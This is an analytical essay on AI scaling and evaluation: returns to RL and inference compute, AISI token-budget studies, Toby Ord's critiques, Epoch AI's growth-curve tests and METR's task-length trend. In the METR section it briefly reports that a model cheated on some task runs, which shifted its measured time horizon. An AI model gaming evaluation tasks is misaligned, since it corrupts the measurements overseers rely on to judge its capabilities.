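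A developer can raise the asymptote by changing one of these. Besides the changes in the table, a better loss function (the formula that turns successes and failures into updates) raised it. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer also raised it, from 52% to 61%. Other choices, including how to average the loss, how to rescale rewards and whether to penalise long answers, mostly changed how fast the model approached its asymptote. The division isn't clean, because once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, undoing any one of them barely moved the asymptote of the 8-billion-parameter model.

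Short experiments can favour the wrong method. According to the fitted curves, the standard setup has made 79% of its possible gain after 5,000 chip-hours, while the setup with longer answers has made only 18% of its own but eventually does better.

Khatri and colleagues tested the curve by fitting it to the first half of a run and comparing its forecast with the second half. The forecasts matched closely, including in the largest run, where they fitted data up to 50,000 chip-hours and continued to 100,000. But the fitted curve had reached 93% of the possible gain by 50,000 hours and rose only to 98% by the end, so a forecast of no further improvement would have missed by at most three percentage points. The test still gave evidence about the shape of the curve, because a power law fitted to the same data predicted an asymptote of 100%, while the logistic curve predicted 64.5% and the run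 levelled off near 65%.

The asymptote is much harder to find in shorter runs. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a curve with a ceiling and a straight line in log compute to RL runs of the model Qwen3-14B. Both fitted the observed scores well, although only the curve implies that returns will run out.

Pretraining also affects what RL can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* found that models with lower prediction error after pretraining scored higher after RL, and that the relationship became more regular as RL compute increased. In the experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger model outperformed the smaller one despite using a sixth as much RL compute. So part of the return to pretraining may appear only after RL, and a study that measures only base models would miss it.

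### How scores rise with the token budget

A trained model can also score higher by working longer. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks and added earlier AISI results on two cybersecurity tests, which brought the total to twelve models and seven benchmarks. Each model had a budget of millions of tokens per attempt, could summarise its earlier work when its context window filled up, and could submit answers repeatedly. In half the attempts on the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was right.

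The table compares the usual token budget in published evaluations with the largest budget tested. Where the usual budget is a range, the table gives the upper end. The last column shows the average gain divided by the number of tenfold increases between the two budgets.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain in points | Points per tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
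| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer, rise about as much per tenfold increase in budget as scores on FrontierMath. The total gain looks very small because the largest budget was only 1.4 times the usual one. The FrontierMath figure is rough, since it comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models.

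McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if its slope over the last doubling of the token budget was less than one point per tenfold increase. By this definition, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten models tested on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million. On The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. The two that had levelled off were the oldest, which got stuck early, and the newest, which completed most of the steps.

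On HealthBench, where models give medical advice that is graded against criteria written by doctors, all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability* suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work. A model can run a program or test an exploit and try again if it fails, but it has no way to test its advice on a HealthBench question. The way attempts ended fits this explanation. When models weren't told whether they were right, every HealthBench attempt ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, while about a third of TerminalBench attempts used up the whole budget.

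HealthBench scores might also have levelled off because the models lacked medical knowledge or because the automated grader didn't score better answers higher. The plateau applies only to a single long attempt. Splitting the same total budget over ten separate attempts raised the share of questions with at least one good answer from 50% to 78%. The models could therefore produce better advice than a single attempt suggested, although this doesn't help a patient who can't tell which of the ten answers is good.

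Feedback makes a similar difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions. Extra tokens raised scores by 15.5 points when models were told whether each answer was right and by 8.3 points when they were not. The lower figure is closer to ordinary use, where no answer key is available.

### How a small budget understates newer models

AISI compared the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens on each of nearly 300 software and hacking tasks with the time a skilled human would need. A task that takes a human ten times as long takes an agent roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, where a stronger model would have the clearest advantage. No model completed The Last Ones, a task that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens.

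AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that frontier models complete 80% of the time. The current frontier models reach roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with 50 million. Across models released over the past year, task length doubled about 60% more often at the larger budget. At that rate, it would grow about 28-fold at the larger budget in the time it takes to grow eightfold at the smaller one.

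McFadyen and colleagues found the same tendency on the hacking tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, where newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens. The pattern was weak or absent on the other three tests. The newer models improved mostly by solving harder tasks and solving them more consistently, and less reliably by using fewer tokens.

The token budget can bias a measured return to training in either direction. If every model gets the same small budget, the newest ones look less capable than they are, and returns to training seem to fall. If each model gets the budget its developer chose, a newer model may score higher partly because it used more tokens, which makes returns to training seem too high. Testing every model across the same range of budgets avoids both problems, but few evaluators do so because it is expensive.

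### Ord's argument about the o1 charts

OpenAI introduced o1 with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME mathematics competition, one against training compute and the other against inference compute. In *The Scaling Paradox*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that the straight lines on these logarithmic charts show steeply falling returns. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), he adds that scores also rose in an almost straight line between 20% and 80% when researchers used brute force, running a model up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best answer. The charts alone therefore can't show that o1 uses compute better than repeated guessing would.

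Ord's other example is o3, which did far better than o1 on ARC-AGI's visual puzzles. But the chart of those results doesn't show the two models at the same cost. The expensive version of o3 used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheap version of o1 and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. Ord would be more impressed by a curve with a higher plateau or a steeper slope, because extra spending on an old model can't produce either.

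In *How well does RL scale?* (2025), Ord compares the slopes of the two o1 charts. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Matching the gain from inference would take a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute. This is consistent with a later OpenAI chart, in which accuracy rises from 26% to 88% as RL compute increases 10,000-fold.

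On the log-odds scale, these returns are constant rather than diminishing. RL adds about 0.7 per tenfold increase in compute on the o1 chart and 0.76 over the longer range. Ord is right that each extra point of accuracy takes a lot of compute, but the charts show no sign that RL was helping less as OpenAI used more of it.

Ord's more worrying point is that RL could grow enormously only while it was a small part of the training budget, so that growth can't be repeated. When RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total cost of training by only 9%. The same increase multiplies the total by 5.5 when RL already costs as much as pretraining, as it apparently did for Grok 4.

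Ord estimates that matching the benefit of a hundredfold increase in pretraining would take a millionfold increase in RL. This assumes that a hundredfold increase in training is worth a thousandfold increase in inference. But in Jones's Hex experiments, one of Ord's two sources, a tenfold increase in training is worth about a 15-fold increase in inference, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 225-fold. With that figure, the required increase in RL is about 50,000-fold, which is a twentieth of Ord's estimate but still discouraging.

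Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL helps largely by making longer answers useful, but questions the 10,000-fold figure because OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes and Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as the curve for GRPO, the older method behind DeepSeek-R1, though these experiments used much less compute than OpenAI's.

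Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last, because the cost of reaching a given capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath. Eight months later, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the cost. This argument addresses the cost of matching last year's capability, but it is less helpful for predicting how much a developer will gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

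One commenter on Ord's essay argued that RL raises the level at which extra inference stops helping, so an older model couldn't catch up however long it worked. Ord agreed that RL makes longer reasoning useful, but replied that users then have to pay for that reasoning every time. Another questioned Ord's explanation that RL scales poorly because it gives the model so little information per unit of compute. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same information, its curve would move to the right but keep its slope. The slope would be lower only if RL became less informative as training went on.

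*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a LessWrong post, accepts the logarithmic returns but points out that a $100,000 query might still be worthwhile if it solved an open research problem that a $100 query could not.

### Longer tasks or more effort per task

Epoch AI's reply also refers to the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who distinguishes two reasons for rising inference costs. Models may use more compute because they are doing longer tasks, for which a human would also charge more, or they may use more compute on tasks of the same length to succeed where they would otherwise fail. Greenblatt calls only the second case "inference scaling", and separates the two by comparing the cost of the AI with the cost of a human doing the same work.

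If an agent spends $10 on a job that would cost $100 in wages, and its successor spends $100 on a job that would cost $1,000, inference spending has risen tenfold but AI labour is as affordable as before relative to human labour. The o3 result on ARC-AGI is a clear example of AI labour becoming less affordable, because the puzzle stayed the same and the model cost a thousand times as much as a person.

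Greenblatt expects a model's cost to grow in proportion to task length at first, as a human's does. Beyond some length, he expects the model to struggle and each further increase to take disproportionately more compute. Better models would reach that point at longer task lengths. AISI's finding that token use grows roughly in line with human working time fits the initial proportional growth, at least for software and hacking.

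Ord replied that the early part of the curve looks even better than proportional. On METR's charts, the length of task that some models could complete seemed to grow as the fifth power of compute, so doubling compute multiplied the length by 32. Ord also noted that the most economical point on each curve could be getting more expensive with each new model, even per hour of human work replaced.

Greenblatt replied that METR's curves come from stopping agents early and don't show the best a model could do on a small budget. An agent with a budget of millions of tokens may spend the first half exploring and finish nothing until late. Stopping it early would make it seem to achieve little on small budgets and then improve suddenly on larger ones. The increasing returns could therefore come from how METR drew the curves. Settling this would require runs in which agents are told their budget in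 advance.

The post *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting less affordable* compares AI and human costs more directly. It finds that the ratio of AI cost to human cost, measured at the task length each model completes half the time, has not risen across successive frontier models. That task length still doubled about every three months when spending on each task was capped at 1/32 of the human cost. Ord had found moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially.

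This cap, set at a fraction of human cost, allows more tokens for longer tasks, while AISI gave every task the same 2.5 million. That difference may explain why this cap had only a small effect while AISI's trend was much slower under its limit. Together, the results suggest that newer models need more tokens mainly because they attempt longer work, which supports Greenblatt's view. A commenter on Greenblatt's argument warned that this may not hold for poorly specified jobs, where an agent without enough context could spend heavily on wrong approaches.

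### Training compute at equal inference budgets

In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) grouped models by training compute and compared the ten best scores in each group at similar token use. The groups with more training compute scored higher at any inference budget, which suggests that extra tokens cannot fully make up for less training compute. Scores also levelled off at high token use in every period studied, although newer models could generally use more tokens before this happened.

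Up to that plateau, developers can trade one kind of compute for the other. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with around 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 inference tokens, and models trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but these figures differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders. That factor is close to the 15 that Jones found in Hex. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the groups mix companies and release dates, and models with more training compute also tend to have better methods.

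OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a cleaner comparison because they were released on the same day. The larger model, with nine times the training compute, scored higher at every level of reasoning effort. It also gained about five times as much per additional token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench. Ruiloba Portilla suggests that larger models benefit most from extra tokens on hard tests, while smaller ones can catch up on easier tests. But the gains are in ordinary benchmark scores, so the larger model may have gained less on tau2-bench because it had less room to improve.

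## Epoch AI's test of eight growth curves

Pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute are hard to add up, so many forecasters plot capability against release date instead of compute, then fit a curve and extend it. They have to choose the shape of the curve, and past data often fit several shapes equally well.

Suppose the best score on a benchmark was 2% at first and 8% two years later. The table shows later values for three curves that pass through both points. Two are logistic curves, with ceilings of 40% and 100%, and the third is an exponential that doubles every year.

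| Year | Logistic, ceiling 40% | Logistic, ceiling 100% | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 4 | 21.7% | 27.0% | 32.0% |
| 6 | 34.0% | 61.2% | 128% (impossible) |

After one year, the curves differ by about 0.1 percentage points. That difference is too small to detect on a 1,000-question test, where a score of 4% has a standard error of about 0.6 points. By year 6, the two logistic forecasts are 27 points apart.

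Far below its ceiling A, a logistic curve with steepness b and midpoint t₀ is almost an exponential:

$$\frac{A}{1+e^{-b(t-t_0)}} \approx \left(A\,e^{-bt_0}\right)e^{bt}$$

Early data determine b and the product in brackets, but not the ceiling, A. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint about a year later hardly changes the early part of the curve. The ceiling starts to matter near the midpoint, where growth stops speeding up. In the example, the two logistic curves are about one percentage point apart in year 3 and five points apart in year 4, just after the lower one has passed its midpoint of 20%.

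Owen (2024) had the same difficulty when extrapolating language models' benchmark scores from training compute. According to Ho and colleagues, Owen found that compute predicts scores moderately well, but that forecasts are especially hard before scores on a benchmark start to rise steeply. Ho and colleagues suspect a similar problem in their own capability scale. Few models do well on the newest benchmarks, so nearly all the data come from the flat part of the curve before the rise, and the fit probably exaggerates how difficult those benchmarks are.

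### Predicting six months ahead

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compares growth curves by hiding the later data, fitting each curve to the rest and checking which predicts the hidden data best. It does this for four measures of progress. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second is the logarithm of METR's task length. The third is a mathematics index that Epoch AI built from individual questions in MATH Level 5, FrontierMath, a mock AIME and other competitions. The fourth is a similar index from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems.

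Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. In the formulas, y is the measure and t is the time in years since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Progress over time |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $y = a + bt$ | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest | Can jump and change speed |
| Line with at most one bend | Two joined segments if the data justify them | Can change speed once |
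| Log-augmented line | $y = a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Speeds up very gradually |
| Quadratic | $y = a + bt + ct^2$ | Speeds up at a steady rate |
| Power law | $y = a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with p > 1 | Speeds up |
| Exponential | $y = a + be^{ct}$ | Speeds up in proportion to the gain so far |
| Hyperbolic | $y = a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Task length is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means that task length grows exponentially, and an exponential curve means that it grows faster than exponentially.

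For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to data up to June 2024 and measured its errors on later models. It then added one more observation and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, partly because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is. The broad conclusions were the same for all four ways.

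Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the ECI, task length and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that progress may not have accelerated there because developers have not targeted this unusual setting in reinforcement learning. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in trend.

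The winning split relied on hindsight, because a forecaster in June 2024 couldn't have drawn a separate line for reasoning models. OpenAI didn't release the first ones until September. The "reasoning" label also covers several changes that came at about the same time, including more reinforcement learning and more inference compute, so the better fit doesn't show which of them mattered.

Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate. To find close alternatives, it reranked the curves after removing single observations or a tenth of the data at a time. A curve counted as one of the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these reruns. This check is rough, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and doesn't give the probability that any curve is right.

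Six months is also too short to distinguish curves that differ greatly over longer periods. Suppose one forecast has the ECI rising by 14 points a year forever, while another starts at the same rate but has the annual rate increase by two points each year. The forecasts differ by a quarter of a point after six months, much less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, but by 25 points after five years.

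### No curve with a ceiling

None of the eight curves levels off. Epoch AI restricted the five curved formulas so that they could only speed up or, in some cases, stay straight. The two curves made of line segments can slow down, but they can't approach a limit gradually. The study therefore supports acceleration over steady growth since 2023, but it didn't test whether a curve that flattens would have predicted better.

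Such a curve is a serious possibility for reasoning models. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the gains from reinforcement learning on a given model soon ran out. If developers are partway through a similar one-off gain, the ECI could rise quickly for a few years and then return to a slower trend. Until that slowdown, a pair of straight lines would forecast the ECI very well.

Adding a logistic curve to the test would have helped only a little. As the example with the two ceilings shows, a logistic curve can fit early data with almost any ceiling. It would probably have scored about as well as the other curves, and its estimated ceiling would have had a very large margin of error. A curve that slows without a ceiling, such as one that rises with the square root of time, would have been more useful because the ECI has no maximum.

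### The April 2024 break

Ho and colleagues had already looked for an acceleration in 2025, with a simpler method. They fitted a line with one bend to the scores of frontier models and found that it fit best with the bend in April 2024. Before that date, capability rose by 0.352 per year in the paper's original units. Afterwards it rose by 0.689 per year, which is 1.95 times as fast and narrowly missed the threshold of two they had set for declaring an acceleration. An Epoch AI newsletter later reported a similar speed-up on the ECI, from about 8 points per year before April 2024 to about 15 after. It also reported a 40% acceleration in METR's task length from October 2024.

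The April 2024 break comes five months before the first reasoning models, but they could still have caused it. Epoch AI's later comparison found a jump as well as faster growth. In its September 2026 data, the line for reasoning models starts nearly five points above the line for other models, and the two would cross in February 2024 if extended back. A fitted curve that can bend but not jump has to start rising early to reach the higher line, so it could place the bend in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September of that year.

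Ho and colleagues tested their method on artificial data. They simulated models whose true abilities they knew, gave each one a random quarter of the benchmarks and added noise. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of speed within two or three months when all models accelerated. When the models hadn't accelerated, it still falsely detected acceleration 38% of the time on average. This rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the period observed.

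With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm is fairly weak evidence of an acceleration. If an acceleration is as likely as not and the method never misses a real one, an alarm raises the probability of an acceleration from 50% to only about 72%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases for further study. The 2024 break is credible mainly because later data and other measures agree with it.

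Epoch AI also tested how well a forecast made at the start of September 2024 would have held up. A straight line fitted to the frontier models released by then slightly underestimated the following year's progress. Epoch AI had deliberately chosen the worst moment for the test, since every model that advanced the frontier after October was a reasoning model. The error was larger when the fit included the sparse data from before 2023, which made the earlier trend flatter. Including that data also lowers the forecast for October 2028 from about 4.4 units to 3.8, or by roughly a year's progress.

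### Whether the tests changed instead

The tests changed in 2024 too, so the same break in several measures could come from a shared flaw in measurement. Ho and colleagues list 17 benchmarks from before December 2023 and 22 from April 2024 or later, with none in between. Many of the older ones test reading, common sense or general knowledge, while many of the newer ones involve mathematics, programming or long multi-step tasks, which reasoning models do best. If the mix of tests shifted towards reasoning just as developers began to train for it, an index of general capability would exaggerate the acceleration.

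Newer tests may also separate models more sharply, because a task with many steps magnifies small improvements in each step. The ECI fits a separate slope to each test, but this corrects for the problem only if enough models were tested on both old and new tests and all the tests' curves have the same shape. METR's measure similarly combines very short software tasks with longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, a single fitted curve could show a speed-up as models moved from one set to the other.

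WeirdML fits this objection rather well, because it is a single test with no such join and shows no break. The three measures that do show a break are also less independent than they look, because the mathematics index and the ECI share several tests, and all three lean towards mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

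But a change of tests over time can't easily explain gaps between models released at about the same time. In the September 2026 data, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scores 141.5 on the ECI, while its non-reasoning model GPT-4.5, released a month later, scores 137.6. Both were evaluated on much the same generation of tests, so a change of tests between the two releases didn't cause the gap, though a different mix of tests might well shrink it.

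Tuning to benchmarks is another possible shared flaw, but Ho and colleagues found little sign of it. They estimated models' capability once from tests that leading developers report in their announcements and once from tests that those developers don't report. The first estimate was higher by 0.12 units, or about three ECI points, but random divisions of the tests often produced differences nearly as large. This comparison doesn't rule out the broader worry that developers and benchmark designers moved towards the same kinds of problem.

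The objection casts doubt on the exact speed-up of two to three times, but reasoning models probably did bring a real improvement. A single test covering a wide range of ability, given in the same form to every leading model since 2023, would better show how large it was. Epoch AI says the shortage of such tests is the main limit on its analysis.

### The trend up to November 2026

Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the record on the ECI had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. The trends come from 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 earlier ones. Extending the slower trend to November 2026 gives a score of about 146, which OpenAI's o3 passed in April 2025.

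When Epoch AI took those data, the record was still Claude Fable 5's 162.5 from June, nearly three points below the trend. The gap was not necessarily a sign of slowing progress, because a trend line through record-setting models keeps rising between records. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which brought the record back to the trend line with a score of 166, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

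Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, above the previous high of 169. The September trend line gives 168.0 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of 164.5 to 174.1. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the top of that interval. This single result is a good reason to doubt that progress has levelled off, but it is only weak evidence for replacing the straight line with a steeper curve.

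Part of the six-point lead may also come from changes in the index. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, but it scored 166 in an Epoch AI newsletter of 23 October. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 by November. If Fable 5.2's score includes a similar three-point revision, the model would score about 171 on the earlier scale, which is still above the line but well inside the interval.

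Epoch AI has also changed its statistical method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, presents the new version as giving better-justified estimates of uncertainty, but its scores may not be strictly comparable with the September trend. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the log-odds of a perfect score are infinite, so the index has to treat it as slightly lower. Treating it as 99.9% instead of 99% adds 2.3 log-odds, and perfect scores are most common among the strongest models.

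The choice of tests can also shift a leading model's score by the equivalent of several months of progress. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a version of the index limited to mathematics and 164 on one limited to software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. By mid-November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led the overall index, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on tasks taken from its own work.

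### Why the trend doesn't give the return to compute

Developers have improved their methods, raised their spending and let models work longer on each answer, so a gain of 14 points a year does not by itself show that extra compute still brings gains at the frontier. If training compute grows fivefold a year (0.7 orders of magnitude), very different returns to compute fit the same trend.

| Return to compute (points per tenfold) | Yearly gain from compute | Yearly gain from everything else |
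|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.5 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 15 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 20 | 14 | 0 |

The return to compute could even be falling while the trend stays straight. Suppose it drops from 10 to 5 points per tenfold increase in compute over two years. The yearly gain from compute then falls from 7 to 3.5 points. The trend stays straight if the yearly gain from better methods rises from 7 to 10.5 points. This is plausible because developers who get less from pretraining have good reason to put more effort into other methods.

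DeepSeek's models show that the index can rise several points with little extra training compute. DeepSeek-V3 scores 133.1, and R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model and released less than a month later, scores 139.7. By the earlier estimates, R1 used only about a fifth more training compute. At 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, the extra compute would add less than one point. Most of the 6.6-point gain must have come from the new training method and the longer answers it made possible.

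Statistical adjustment doesn't solve the problem, because compute and release date rise together. Ho and colleagues' regression on both implied that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by about 20× a year. When they took the return to compute from a single line fitted through all the models, the estimated reduction fell to about 3× a year.

They also compared models of different dates that used similar amounts of compute. At fixed compute, the median gain was about 0.4 units a year. Since the frontier as a whole rose by 0.55 units a year, this would leave only 0.15 for compute growth, equivalent to about 5 ECI points per tenfold increase. But the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year. At around 4 × 10^26 FLOP, they were 1.2 units a year, more than twice the frontier's total rate of improvement. Taken literally, this would mean extra compute had made the best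 models worse. Each estimate at that level is based on only three models, so it is very weak evidence of the true return.

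## Task length and forecasts for slower compute growth

Different assumptions about returns to compute can fit the same past trend but lead to different forecasts if compute growth slows. Task length, which METR measures by how long people take to do a task, makes the difference easier to picture because it has a familiar unit and no fixed maximum.

### How METR measures task length

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of their successful times. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. We can write the curve as

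$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where t is the time a task takes a human and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% task length, or time horizon, is h. If β is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as h and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

Task length measures difficulty by how long humans take, and agents usually finish several times faster. The human times are closer to a new hire's than to those of someone who already knows the project. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people or copies of a model could split them up.

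METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these estimates from an enlarged set of 228 tasks:

| Model | 50% task length | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0 hours | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR originally found that task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With an enlarged set of tasks, it found a doubling time of 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. The choice of tasks accounts for some of the faster growth, since the new set lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%.

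### Too few long tasks

The estimates are least reliable for the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a human eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that task lengths above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got about 11, 71 or more than 270 hours depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated, and it considers none of these figures robust.

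METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that task length now doubles about every 3.6 months and has reached roughly one human work week for models such as GPT-6 Astra. An earlier post, *METR Time Horizons*, included a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026 among its scenarios, but there is no sign of that slowdown yet.

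The trend covers work that a program can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of those evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The growth rate is more certain than the task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide every task length by 2.3. That error wouldn't change the growth rate if it affected short and long tasks equally, but it would if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which the reanalysis couldn't test.

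### Ten times the compute, five times the task length

METR plots task length against release date. The LessWrong post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* instead plots it against Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. On the fitted line, task length grows by a factor of 10^0.694, or about five, for each tenfold increase in compute.

That figure overstates the return to compute because newer models are also built with better methods. Qwen2-72B used about as much compute as GPT-3.5 but completes much longer tasks. The author acknowledges this and describes the result as the combined effect of ten times the compute and an unknown improvement in methods. The fit is also not very close (R² = 0.73), and task length tracked release date better than it tracked compute. When the fit included only four GPT models, the multiplier fell to 3.2.

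The author also extended the line to 10^31 FLOP, where it gives a task length of about two and a half months. If those months count all 24 hours of each day, the same line gives GPT-6 Astra about three hours at its estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of a work week. One commenter had pointed out that the old slope was unlikely to hold once reinforcement learning became a large part of training.

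Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to hold methods fixed by comparing models within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They inferred most of the task lengths from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models directly, though less carefully than METR usually does. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope shared by all of them explained 91% of the remaining variation. They estimated this slope at 0.454, so ten times the compute multiplies task length by 10^0.454, or about 2.8.

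Task length levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues suspected this was because Meta trained its small and large models on the same amount of text, as discussed earlier for Llama 3.1. They replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same prediction error under Hoffmann's formula. The shared slope then explained 95% of the variation, but a slight bend remained. They don't treat the result as decisive because it covers only two model families.

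### How small gains per step compound

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) suggests that agents often fail because they can't string enough actions together, more than because they lack the skill for any single step. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that this makes short tests a poor guide to the value of further scaling. With independent steps, as in the earlier multiplication example, and no way to correct mistakes, a model with accuracy p per step completes H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives

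$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For a 50% success rate, the task lengths are as follows:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

Successive accuracy gains of 9, 0.9 and 0.09 percentage points each increase the task length, H, about tenfold. When accuracy is close to 100%, H is approximately 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the task length.

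If each tenfold increase in compute adds b to the log-odds of a correct step, then when accuracy is near 100%, the error rate shrinks by a factor of e^b and task length grows by the same factor. With b = 0.8, task length grows 2.2-fold. The MIT slopes of 1.096 for smaller models and 0.467 for larger ones would give 3.0-fold and 1.6-fold growth if they applied to single steps. Compounding can explain why a test near its ceiling looks flat while task length keeps growing, but a real fall in the log-odds slope would still slow that growth. Growth also stops if errors reach a floor. If a model fails one step in 1,000 for a reason that scale can't fix, its task length will never exceed 693 steps.

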